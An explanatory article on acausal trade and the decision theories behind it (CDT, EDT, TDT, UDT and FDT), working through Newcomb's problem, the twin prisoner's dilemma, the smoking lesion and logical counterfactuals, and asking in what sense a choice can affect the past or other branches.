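# Acausal trade and timeless decision theory: can publishing or withholding information affect other branches or the past?

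## Causal, evidential and logical dependence

Acausal trade is an exchange in which each party benefits the other because it expects the other to do likewise, without any contact between them. The idea comes from decision theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. It rests on the claim that when several agents run the same reasoning, each should choose as if deciding for all of them, even where no signal can pass between them. Several theories share this claim: Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT, 2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT, 2010), and TDT's successor, functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*.

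Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to publish a finding that could do a lot of good but could also help someone do damage. She believes that, in places she can never communicate with, researchers almost identical to her face the same decision, with the same training, evidence and ways of reasoning. Whatever reasoning she follows, they are presumably following it too, so perhaps she should compare what happens if they all publish with what happens if they all withhold. Yet she can't affect what the others do, which makes them seem irrelevant to her decision. Philosophers have mostly debated this question using the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, where the stakes are exact.

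### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

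The twin prisoner's dilemma has no predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms with no means of communicating, and each must either cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason the same way, from the same considerations. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. (The dollars stand for how much the agent values each outcome, so worries about the diminishing value of money are beside the point.)

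David Lewis argued in 1979 that these are really one problem, and with the payoffs above they share even their numbers:

| The agent's choice | Twin cooperates, or box B is full | Twin defects, or box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, or take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect, or take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. In either column of the table the bottom row is better by $1,000, and nothing the agent does now can move her from one column to the other. If *p* is her probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better whatever the value of *p*, so she takes both boxes. She defects against her twin for the same reason. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. With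 the boxes, too, she usually gets only $1,000, because the predictor foresaw her choice and left box B empty.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that you would most like to learn you had performed. Its best-known form is Richard Jeffrey's. The *Preface to this edition* (2016) of *Rational Decision and Causality* describes Jeffrey's expected utility as an average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by the agent's degree of belief that she will get it given that she performs the act. For one-boxing, that is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. For two-boxing, it is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the first figure as $999,000 when they discuss EDT, which looks like a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same calculation under FDT.) In the twin case, learning that you had cooperated would mean learning that you had a million dollars.

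EDT recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. If she is right with probability *q*, whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing has the higher expected value on EDT when *q* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is when *q* is above 0.5005. The threshold is the same for a twin who matches the agent's choice with probability *q*. On CDT, no level of accuracy is enough to justify one-boxing. The disagreement is therefore about whether a correlation that the agent's act does not cause should count at all.

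One-boxers point out that they end up rich. The traditional reply is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that a sensible person who finds an empty box has had bad luck but made no mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can always be rigged in favour of a bad theory. For example, a predictor could pay only people who decide by picking the alphabetically first action. But they deny that Newcomb's predictor is like this, because she responds only to the act she expects, however the agent arrives at it. Anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. That seems right, and it answers the charge that the problem singles out one theory for punishment. But it will not persuade a causal decision theorist, who will still object that the box was filled before she chose, so she gains nothing by leaving the $1,000.

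Nobody has met such a predictor, and Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection of the same name, calls the familiar version with the boxes fantastical. Spencer allows, though, that problems with the same structure could arise in real life when a central bank sets policy, when people vote under first-past-the-post, or when two parties face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In these cases, people's choices correlate, or people act on guesses about each other.

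### How philosophers divide

David Bourget and David Chalmers put Newcomb's problem to professional philosophers in their 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Of the 1,071 who gave a view, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one box, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two, and 30.81% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. (Respondents could endorse more than one option, so the figures add up to slightly over 100%.) Another 714, or 40% of all respondents, skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough.

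Specialists favor two-boxing much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary by a convinced one-boxer, breaks the answers down by field. Of 48 decision theorists, 21% chose one box and 73% chose two. The commentator calls them "astonishingly wrong". In the narrower set of departments used for comparison with the 2009 survey, the only fields with more one-boxers than two-boxers were aesthetics and ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, but these had only 14 and 17 answers respectively, too few to support much of a conclusion. Among lay readers who sent in their opinions decades ago, after Martin Gardner wrote about the problem in *Scientific American*, 483 of 652, about 74%, said they would take one box.

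It is hard to know how much weight the specialists' verdict deserves. They have thought about the problem longest, but 48 is a small group, and people who find two-boxing natural may be more likely to enter the field. The figure does show that anyone who wants the researcher to take her distant counterparts into account starts from a minority position among decision theorists. Not all one-boxers support that position either. Bourget and Chalmers didn't ask for reasons, and a person can one-box on purely evidential grounds while thinking that talk of shared computations is nonsense.

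### Cause, evidence and shared computation

Yudkowsky and Soares want to one-box without accepting EDT, so they need a relation broader than causal dependence but narrower than evidential dependence. They illustrate this relation with a pair of pocket calculators.

A scribe in Paris watches a calculator add 6288 and 1048 and writes down the result. The display causes her to write 7336, and if it had shown a different number, she would have written that instead. This is ordinary cause and effect, and CDT accounts for it.

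Suppose a second calculator, perhaps of a quite different design, is working out the same sum on the far side of the globe, and neither machine affects the other. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can still be fairly sure that the other will show 7336 too, though a cosmic ray might have hit a circuit or they might have misread the number. Such errors weaken the link between the machines but do not remove it, because both compute the same function, which has only one value for that input. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of the two systems "subjunctively depends" on the function. Subjunctive dependence, or logical dependence, is a relation between systems whose behaviour depends on the same function, whether or not one causes the other. The scribe's note also counts, because what she writes depends on the output of the sum. On this account, causal dependence is a special case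 of subjunctive dependence.

The calculators' colours do not depend on each other in this way. Suppose the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The same would be true if the colours matched because both machines came from a factory batch made in a single colour. Seeing one would then be excellent evidence about the other's colour, but painting the Paris machine green would not change the one in Tokyo. One fact can be arbitrarily strong evidence for another without the kind of dependence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

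The standard case of evidence without dependence is the smoking lesion problem, which comes from Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion that makes people love smoking causes cancer in 99% of those who have it. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under the standard form of EDT she should refrain, because smoking would be strong evidence that she has the lesion, even though refraining cannot remove a lesion she already has. Under CDT she should smoke, which most people consider the sensible answer. She should also smoke under some repaired versions of EDT, but under those versions she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem too.

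In both cases the important fact is settled before the agent chooses, but Yudkowsky and Soares treat the predictor differently from the lesion because she made her prediction by modelling the agent's decision. Her model and the agent are like two calculators working on the same sum, whereas the lesion calculates nothing. They support this distinction with a test from Yudkowsky's 2010 work. Suppose a follower of CDT is offered two binding commitments, one to take a single box, made before the prediction, and one to give up smoking, made before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first and refuse the second, so the cases differ by her own standards. But a causal decision theorist can accept the test and still two-box, because an early commitment is one of the causes of the prediction. Once the predictor has left, the agent's choice can no longer affect the prediction causally. The test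 cannot settle whether she still has any reason to one-box at that point, which is the question in dispute.

A common cause might also explain why two calculators on Earth agree, since they share the same mathematics and perhaps the same engineers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore place the calculators on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens have discovered arithmetic independently. The displays would still agree, and it is hard to name an event that makes them agree. The example is convincing for addition. It is less clear that two people deciding about a publication compute one function in the way that two calculators do, and the argument needs something like that to be true.

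Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT's reliance on logical counterfactuals its main drawback relative to CDT. To choose, an FDT agent has to ask what would follow if her decision function gave a different output from the one it in fact gives. This is like asking what the world would be like if 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to answer such questions.

### What "acausal" and "branch" mean

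A connection is acausal when it does not run through cause and effect. Neither side affects the other, whether through a hidden signal or a cause that works backwards in time. The twins in their separate rooms are connected in this way, and so are the human and alien calculators. In the researcher's case, publication causes her own readers to learn something, and it is also evidence about what her counterparts do. If she and they really are running the same reasoning, their choices and hers depend on the same computation. That shared dependence is the acausal link that a follower of FDT would take into account.

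Where those counterparts are supposed to be is a separate question. People often use "other branches" loosely to mean courses of events other than our own, and the phrase covers largely unrelated things.

A quantum branch belongs to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that view, when a measurement has several possible results, all of them occur, each in its own branch, and people in different branches then have no practical way to contact each other. If the interpretation is true, a counterpart in another branch is as real as the researcher and shares her whole life up to the point where the branches separated. The interpretation is far from being the consensus. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 19% of the 556 philosophers who answered favoured many-worlds, slightly fewer than the 22% who favoured hidden-variable theories.

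The case of a distant region requires only a very large universe, not a particular interpretation of quantum mechanics. If the universe is large enough, it may contain a person very like the researcher, at a desk very like hers, too far away for light to travel between them. The two would share no personal history. Like the human and alien calculators, they would agree only because their reasoning is similar.

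A merely counterfactual world is one that could have been actual but is not. If a one-boxer opens box B and finds the million, the world in which she took both boxes and found B empty is counterfactual. On the usual view nobody lives in that world, so nobody there can gain or lose by anything she does. Such worlds can still matter to her, because a predictor in the actual world may act on what she *would* do in situations that never arise. For example, a colleague with sensitive data may guess that the researcher would publish it, and so decide not to show it to her. She then never gets to see the data because of what she would have done with it.

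## How timeless and functional decision theory choose

An agent compares her options by imagining that she takes each one, and decision theorists disagree about what else she should imagine changing. Under CDT, only her act and its effects change. Under EDT, anything that her act would be evidence about changes too. Under TDT, UDT and FDT, she imagines that the calculation she is carrying out has a different result, wherever anyone carries it out. These three theories differ over how she should use her observations and whether she should choose one act at a time or a whole policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make.

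### From UDT and TDT to FDT

By the summer of 2009, Yudkowsky had mentioned TDT on LessWrong but had not published it. Wei Dai saw little hope of reading it soon and posted an alternative on 13 August, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai's alternative later became known as UDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to take the place of a computer program, S. The program receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sense data, and must return an output. If S returns Y, any other program that runs S as a subroutine on the same input will also get Y, as will any program that instead uses a subroutine that always agrees with S.

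Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it, possibly in several places. S has a list of programs the universe might be and a measure of how good each way they could run would be. For each possible output, S estimates how these programs would run, and it returns the output with the highest expected value. The estimates come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", but Dai does not specify how it works.

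Dai's program S never updates on its input in the usual sense. A Bayesian agent lowers the probability of worlds that do not fit her observations before choosing, whereas S keeps all the candidate worlds at their original weights. S can ignore a world that never gives it the input X if nothing in that world depends on what it does with X, because that world turns out the same whatever S returns. That condition fails in some worlds, such as the one in which the researcher's colleague withholds her data for fear that the researcher would publish it. A Bayesian who has received the data has ruled that world out, but S still counts it. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, motivates this approach with a problem called counterfactual mugging, in which followers of CDT and EDT turn down a deal that they would have accepted beforehand.

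Dai uses an urn to show that a program that never revises its probabilities need not ignore evidence. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the program states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The program aims for the best average score over every possible order of draws. The best rule is the ordinary one, which is to divide the number of red balls left by the number of balls left. That gives 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. The program therefore makes the same predictions as one that does revise its probabilities. The two differ only when what the program would do in one course of events affects another.

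Dai's first version chose a single output for the input at hand, which is not enough when copies of an agent need to do different things. Suppose one copy of a program receives the number 1 and another receives the number 2. Each must answer A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. The copy with the number 1 should answer A if the other will answer B, and B if the other will answer A, so it can't settle on either. The program can solve this by choosing a policy for both inputs at once. The two best policies are "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2", and identical programs will break the tie in the same way.

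Dai made this change in February 2010. People sometimes credit it to the original post, and a commenter on *UDT1.01*, a later account of the theory, corrects a reader who had done so. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as a formula. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

where *E* ranges over the ways the world could run, *U*(*E*) is how good each would be, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*. She finds the best mapping, *f*\*, before she looks at any input. When the input X arrives, she returns *f*\*(X).

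Yudkowsky answered Dai's first post within a week with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which tells the agent to choose as though she controlled the result of the abstract computation she implements, including the results of every other copy and simulation of it. The longer argument came a year later and starts from causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Judea Pearl worked out the rules for reasoning with them. One is that if neither of two events affects the other and you know everything about their causes, learning about one should tell you nothing more about the other.

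Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that ordinary causal graphs break this rule. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have fully inspected both but haven't worked out the answer. Someone you trust has told you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think each is equally likely. Since you know all the physical causes, the rule implies a 25% chance that both screens will show 669,186. But the right figure is 50%, because the screens will agree. Yudkowsky repairs the graph by adding a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. He adds a similar node for the agent's decision, with an arrow to every place where someone runs or simulates her reasoning.

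This is a good argument for the extra node, at least for people who have not done the calculation, but it does not show that an agent should choose as if she were setting the node's value. Yudkowsky accepts that someone could use these diagrams without adopting TDT. He also postpones stating TDT's algorithm formally, because he wants to add more steps.

Unlike Dai's program, a follower of TDT conditions on what she knows about the rest of the universe before choosing an act. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) singled out choosing policies and using logical counterfactuals as the two recent ideas most worth developing. Two years later, FDT combined TDT's graphs with UDT's rule of not updating on observations.

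| Theory | Does the agent update on her observations? | What does she choose? |
|---|---|---|
| UDT, August 2009 | No | An output for the input at hand |
| UDT, February 2010 | No | A policy |
| TDT, 2010 | Yes | An act |
| FDT, 2017 | No | An act in the published rule, though its authors prefer policies |

Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, treat the 2017 and 2020 papers as presentations of the same theory. On that reading, the 2020 paper introduced FDT to a new audience without changing its decision rule.

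### The rule

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in almost the same form:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(*Act* = *a*), *Obs* = *x*)

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(*F* = *a*))

Both rules take three inputs. *P* is the agent's probability distribution, *G* is a graph of which variables depend on which, and *x* is what she has observed. On the right-hand side, *a* is an action, *V* is the value of the outcome to her, and E is the expected value. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest expected value. To apply Pearl's "do" operator, do(*Act* = *a*), she sets the variable *Act* to *a*, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, do(*Act* = one box) changes her winnings but not the prediction, because no arrow runs from her act to the prediction.

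In the second rule, *F* stands for the output of her decision function, which is FDT itself, run on the inputs *P*, *G* and *x*. (Yudkowsky and Soares write this variable as FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*), with the inputs underlined.) Her beliefs therefore have to cover mathematical facts as well as physical ones, and the graph has to show everything that depends on *F*, including her own act and possibly her twin's act or a predictor's model of her.

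The agent's model of the world contains a variable for the result she is trying to work out. This seems circular, but she only needs a name for the result, which she can use without knowing its value. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, shows how to construct data structures that accurately represent themselves in this way.

The rules also treat the observation *x* differently. CDT conditions on *Obs* = *x*, so the agent sets aside every possibility that conflicts with what she has seen. FDT uses *x* only as an input to the function. If she had seen something else, she would intervene on a different variable, the function's output on that other input. She can therefore respond to evidence without ruling out the worlds in which she would have seen something different. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the choice between acts and policies to matter only in some problems with several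 agents, such as the game with the letters A and B.

### Newcomb's problem

Suppose an FDT agent faces the predictor who is right 99% of the time. If she sets *F* to "one box", she is certain to take one box, and box B is 99% likely to be full because the predictor's model of her also depends on *F*. If she sets *F* to "two boxes", box B is 1% likely to be full. Her expected winnings are therefore $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box. The odds and expected winnings are the same under EDT, but there she gets the odds by conditioning on her act, while under FDT she follows the arrows out of *F*.

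Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should take only one box even if she can foresee her own decision. An obvious objection is that if she knows she will take one box, she is almost sure that the million is there, so she might as well take the other $1,000 too. They reply that she cannot imagine taking both boxes while *F* still has the output "one box". She has to imagine a different output, and in that scenario box B is probably empty, because her confidence that it is full depends on the output being "one box".

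Causal decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates, meaning that it pays better whatever box B contains. Yudkowsky and Soares call this argument circular. They say that holding the prediction fixed while changing the act is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 even though the sum is still 7336. They define dominance differently, holding the logical dependences fixed, and under that definition two-boxing no longer dominates. But a causal decision theorist can just as easily reject FDT's way of imagining alternatives, so dominance cannot decide between the theories unless one of them is already assumed.

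Yudkowsky concedes that no experiment would settle the matter. Followers of all three theories correctly predict the results of doing what their theory recommends, and disagree only about what would have happened if they had done something else.

The remaining way to compare the theories is by how much their followers earn. The critique *On Functional Decision Theory* identifies this standard as the main intuition behind FDT and rejects it in favour of the causal argument for taking both boxes.

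Yudkowsky and Soares support their standard with a version of "Death in Damascus". Death perfectly predicts where people will be, writes the places in his appointment book, and collects them there. He tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Under FDT, what Death has written depends on her decision function, so she will die wherever she goes, and staying saves her $1,000.

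Under CDT she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she wants to flee whenever she expects to stay, and to stay whenever she expects to flee. James Joyce proposes that she stay with probability 50.05% and flee with probability 49.95%, which makes both options look equally good to her. If someone then offers her, for $1, a truly random coin whose result even Death cannot predict, letting it decide would give her a 50% chance of survival, when otherwise she has none. But she declines, because she already calculates as if her chance were about even. On her figures, choosing with or without the coin is worth $499,500 before the coin's price. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $500,500, which seems to be a slip.) This is a serious problem for that version of CDT, but it does not show that FDT is right, since CDT's defenders could look for a better way to handle unstable choices.

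Comparing earnings can also favor CDT over the new theories. A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a prisoner's dilemma in which you submit a program to play for you. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. Your opponent is a TDT program that assigns equal probability to your having submitted a TDT program or a CDT one. Its expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating, because your program would also cooperate if it were TDT, and 1 from defecting. So it cooperates, and you get 5 if you submitted TDT and 6 if you submitted CDT.

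Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for cases where the other party responds directly to what the agent decides, not to how the agent's decision depends on the other party's. He and Soares later claimed only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They have no formal definition of fairness, which makes the claim hard to test.

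### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Under CDT and EDT, a model of Newcomb's problem also works for this one if cancer replaces the prediction and smoking replaces two-boxing. This relabelling fails under FDT because an arrow runs from *F* to the prediction, since the predictor modelled the agent's reasoning, but no arrow runs from *F* to the cancer.

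To work out the numbers, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and that people without it slightly dislike smoking. The lesion therefore settles which of two decision functions a person runs, and she cannot tell by introspection which one is hers. Let *p* be her probability that she has the lesion. With it, she has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, worth $10,000. Without it, she has a 99% chance, worth $990,000. Now she supposes that the smoking-lover's function outputs "smoke" and then that it outputs "refrain". Neither supposition changes *p*, so her two expected values are

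smoke: *p* × $11,000 + (1 − *p*) × $990,000

refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × $990,000

(Both lines leave out the same small term, for the chance that she would smoke even without the lesion.) Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. If *p* is one half, the totals are $500,500 for smoking and $500,000 for not smoking. The gain is less than $1,000 because this function controls what she does only if she has the lesion.

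Yudkowsky reached a similar answer under TDT, using an example about chewing gum. A gene makes people chew gum and leaves them prone to fatal throat abscesses, which gum helps to prevent. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. In his graph, the gene determines which computation a person runs but does not affect its result. If everyone who reasons as the agent does gave up gum, the same people would have the gene and more of them would die.

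These examples are weaker evidence against EDT than they seem. Yudkowsky points out that if everyone followed CDT, they would all start chewing gum once they had read the research, and chewing would no longer be evidence about the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly object that if everyone followed EDT in the lesion problem, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion could not be correlated. For the correlation to hold, the agent must live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing that they do. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

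Yudkowsky and Soares offer a simpler case, in which an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she follows EDT and believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray had hit her, which would leave her $900 worse off overall. So she takes the $1, and her belief about herself turns out to be true. Under CDT or FDT she takes the $100, because choosing it does not cause a ray to hit her. Her initial belief is strange, but the example isolates the fault they see in EDT, which is that the agent cannot imagine breaking a correlation that nothing sustains.

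### Where the graph comes from

All these results depend on the arrows in *G*, which are stipulated in the examples. In real cases someone has to work them out, and as of 2023 there was no accepted method for doing so.

This gap dates from 2009, when Dai left the job to the mathematical intuition subroutine. Yudkowsky admitted in the same month that he could not fully say how to draw the graph when one computation only resembles another, or when someone reasons about a computation without running it. He still thought TDT improved on CDT, whose defenders, he said, take their counterfactuals as given. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares considered an operator that would revise an agent's beliefs on the supposition that some mathematical statement is true. They did not know how to define one, so they made the graph an input to the rule. Their equation is precise, but an agent needs the graph to use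 it. They call deriving the graph from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework can handle it.

The difficulty comes from FDT's reliance on logical counterfactuals. An ordinary counterfactual describes something that could have happened, such as the scribe buying a green calculator. But a function that returns "publish" on a certain input could not have returned "withhold" on that input. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 implies that the second calculator shows 7337, and also that it shows 12. The agent needs a way to accept the first conclusion and reject the second.

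Yudkowsky and Soares tried asking instead what would happen if the agent used a different decision function, which is at least possible. This does not help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor modelled the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her choice, she would have to imagine that everyone who modelled her real function got the other function's answer, which is again a logical counterfactual.

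Their main reply is that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also notice when others are predicting them and take it into account. Besides, a follower of FDT only needs to answer a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function gave another output. Yudkowsky had earlier made the related point that an agent does not know which of the outputs she imagines are impossible until she has finished deciding.

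This reply shows that reasoning from an impossible supposition need not be hopeless, but it does less to show which facts should change along with the supposed output. The mathematician can use proofs to work out what follows from the negation of the conjecture, while the researcher deciding whether to publish has no comparable way to work out whether, if she decided differently, a similar but not identical person would too.

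MacDermott and colleagues see the problem as an epistemic one. They work with "mechanised" causal graphs, in which every variable has a second node for the mechanism that sets it. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule. On their account, an agent who follows FDT does two things that a follower of CDT does not. She chooses a decision rule without conditioning on her observations, and she counts logical effects as well as physical ones. Someone could do either without the other, and varying the two separately gives six theories:

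| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

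The last column matters most for acausal trade. Neither twin observes anything before choosing, so refusing to update makes no difference there. A follower of updateless CDT still defects, because physically changing her own rule would leave her twin's unchanged. Under FDT she cooperates only because she reasons that if their shared source code gave a different result for her, it would also do so for her twin. FDT's case for cooperating with a distant counterpart therefore rests on logical dependence, and nobody can yet derive the graph for that part of the theory.

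The epistemic problem is how anyone could learn what the logical effects are. For CDT, an experimenter could in principle assign acts at random to people in the agent's position and record the results. For EDT, she could simply observe what happens to people who choose each option. For FDT, she would need to learn how the world would differ if a function gave a different output everywhere it runs. MacDermott and colleagues say that no one can yet describe how to discover this, even in principle, and that doing so would take something like a formal theory of logical causation. This problem is more basic than the worry that Yudkowsky and Soares answer. People may be able to reason from a given graph of logical dependence, but if two of them disagree about an arrow, nobody knows what evidence would show who is right.

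MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem with updateless EDT, under which an agent picks the decision rule she would most like to learn that she follows, without first conditioning on her observations. She needs only correlations between rules and outcomes, not a theory of logical causation. MacDermott and colleagues think this is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. If they are right, a defender of acausal cooperation could do without logical counterfactuals but would still need evidence for the correlations. An agent facing Newcomb's problem can consult the predictor's track record, but nobody can collect data on counterparts too far away for light to reach.

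## In what sense a choice could affect the past or another branch

An FDT agent in Newcomb's problem leaves $1,000 behind because she expects box B to be full if she does. The predictor filled box B or left it empty before she arrived, so she can seem to believe that her choice affects the past. Whether she believes this depends on what "affect" means, and people use the word for at least four different claims.

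### Four claims

None of the theories described so far relies on the boldest claim, that a signal travels back in time or across to another branch. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an FDT agent's reasoning makes "any appeal to a belief in retrocausal physics". They add that an agent who understands modern physics will tell you that information cannot travel backwards in time.

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, a defence of CDT, Gallow considers a case in which news arrives from the future. On Christmas Eve, there are two gifts under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. Santa has packed a toy in one and a lump of coal in the other. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, which makes no difference to who opens which. An oracle, who perceives future events much as other people remember past ones, tells you that the gift you will put the sticker on contains the toy. Putting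 it on your own gift would give you excellent evidence that the toy is yours. But on Gallow's account your choice affects only what the oracle says, not what Santa packed, so under CDT it doesn't matter where you put the sticker. Even when a signal from the future lets your choice affect part of the past, you have no control over the parts the signal doesn't reach.

A weaker claim is that the choice is evidence about the past. In Newcomb's problem everyone accepts this, though under CDT it is no reason to act. Gallow illustrates the disagreement between CDT and EDT with two boxes, Lefty and Righty, which always have the same contents. Each holds $100 if a predictor expected you to take Lefty, and $10 if she expected you to take Righty. Under EDT, Lefty is worth $100 and Righty is worth $10, so you would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty. A friend who could see inside both boxes would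 think you were wasting your money, since Righty contains the same amount. Gallow thinks you control how confident you should be that the boxes hold $100, and mistake this for control over whether they do.

This explains well what is wrong with giving up smoking to get good news about a lesion. It is less effective against FDT, because Gallow stipulates that you have no control over the money. An FDT agent can agree that she has no causal control and still take Lefty, provided the predictor modelled her reasoning. She would rely on a third claim, that the past event and the present choice depend on the same computation. This relation, called subjunctive dependence, does not run forward or backward in time.

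The final claim is that a choice settles which whole history is actual, including the part that has already happened. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the agent to ask, "What would the entire universe look like if the FDT algorithm behaved differently?" Dai's program also compares whole runs of the world. But Yudkowsky and Soares treat the imagined universes as tools for deciding and do not claim that they exist outside the agent's reasoning.

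| Claim | CDT | EDT | TDT, UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal travels back or across | Not assumed | Not assumed | Not assumed |
| The choice is evidence about the past | Often true, but no reason to act | A reason to act | Often true, but not enough on its own |
| The past event and the choice depend on one computation | Possibly true, but no reason to act | Matters only as a source of evidence | A reason to act |
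| The choice settles which whole history is actual | Only as far as its effects reach | The agent learns which history is actual | Yes, including parts of the past |

### Settling the past without changing it

The case that an agent can control the past is strongest when the agent is a deterministic computer program. Suppose that on Monday someone copies the program and locks the copy away. On Friday the original faces a prisoner's dilemma and cooperates. Someone then unlocks the copy and gives it exactly the same inputs, and it cooperates too. If the original had defected, so would the copy. The original could write anything on a whiteboard and know that the copy would write the same thing on its own. It could not make the two boards differ, even if it tried.

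The locked copy did not change during the week. It was already true on Monday that this program, given these inputs, would cooperate, and Friday's deliberation did not change that fact from false to true. Some philosophers still say the program controlled the fact. They point out that nobody changes the future in that sense either, since only one future will ever happen. When people say they control the future, they mean that what happens depends on what they choose, and here a fact about Monday also depends on what the program chooses.

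The past controls the program in the sense that whoever wrote and copied it fixed both outputs. But in a deterministic world, the past controls every choice in that sense, including those that CDT handles without difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar answer to the charge that FDT agents are deluded about what they control. A deterministic CDT agent decides by imagining that she takes different actions, though she can take only one, just as an FDT agent decides by imagining that her function returns different outputs, though it can return only one. They argue that if the impossibility of the alternatives rules out control for the FDT agent, it also rules out control for the CDT agent.

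In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz does not accept that the two theories are on a par. When a causal decision theorist imagines taking one box, he says, she imagines that her decision function has that output on this occasion, and the leading versions of CDT do this without supposing anything impossible. So the reply from Yudkowsky and Soares may show that FDT agents are no more confused about free will than anyone else, but it does not show that the prediction should vary with the choice.

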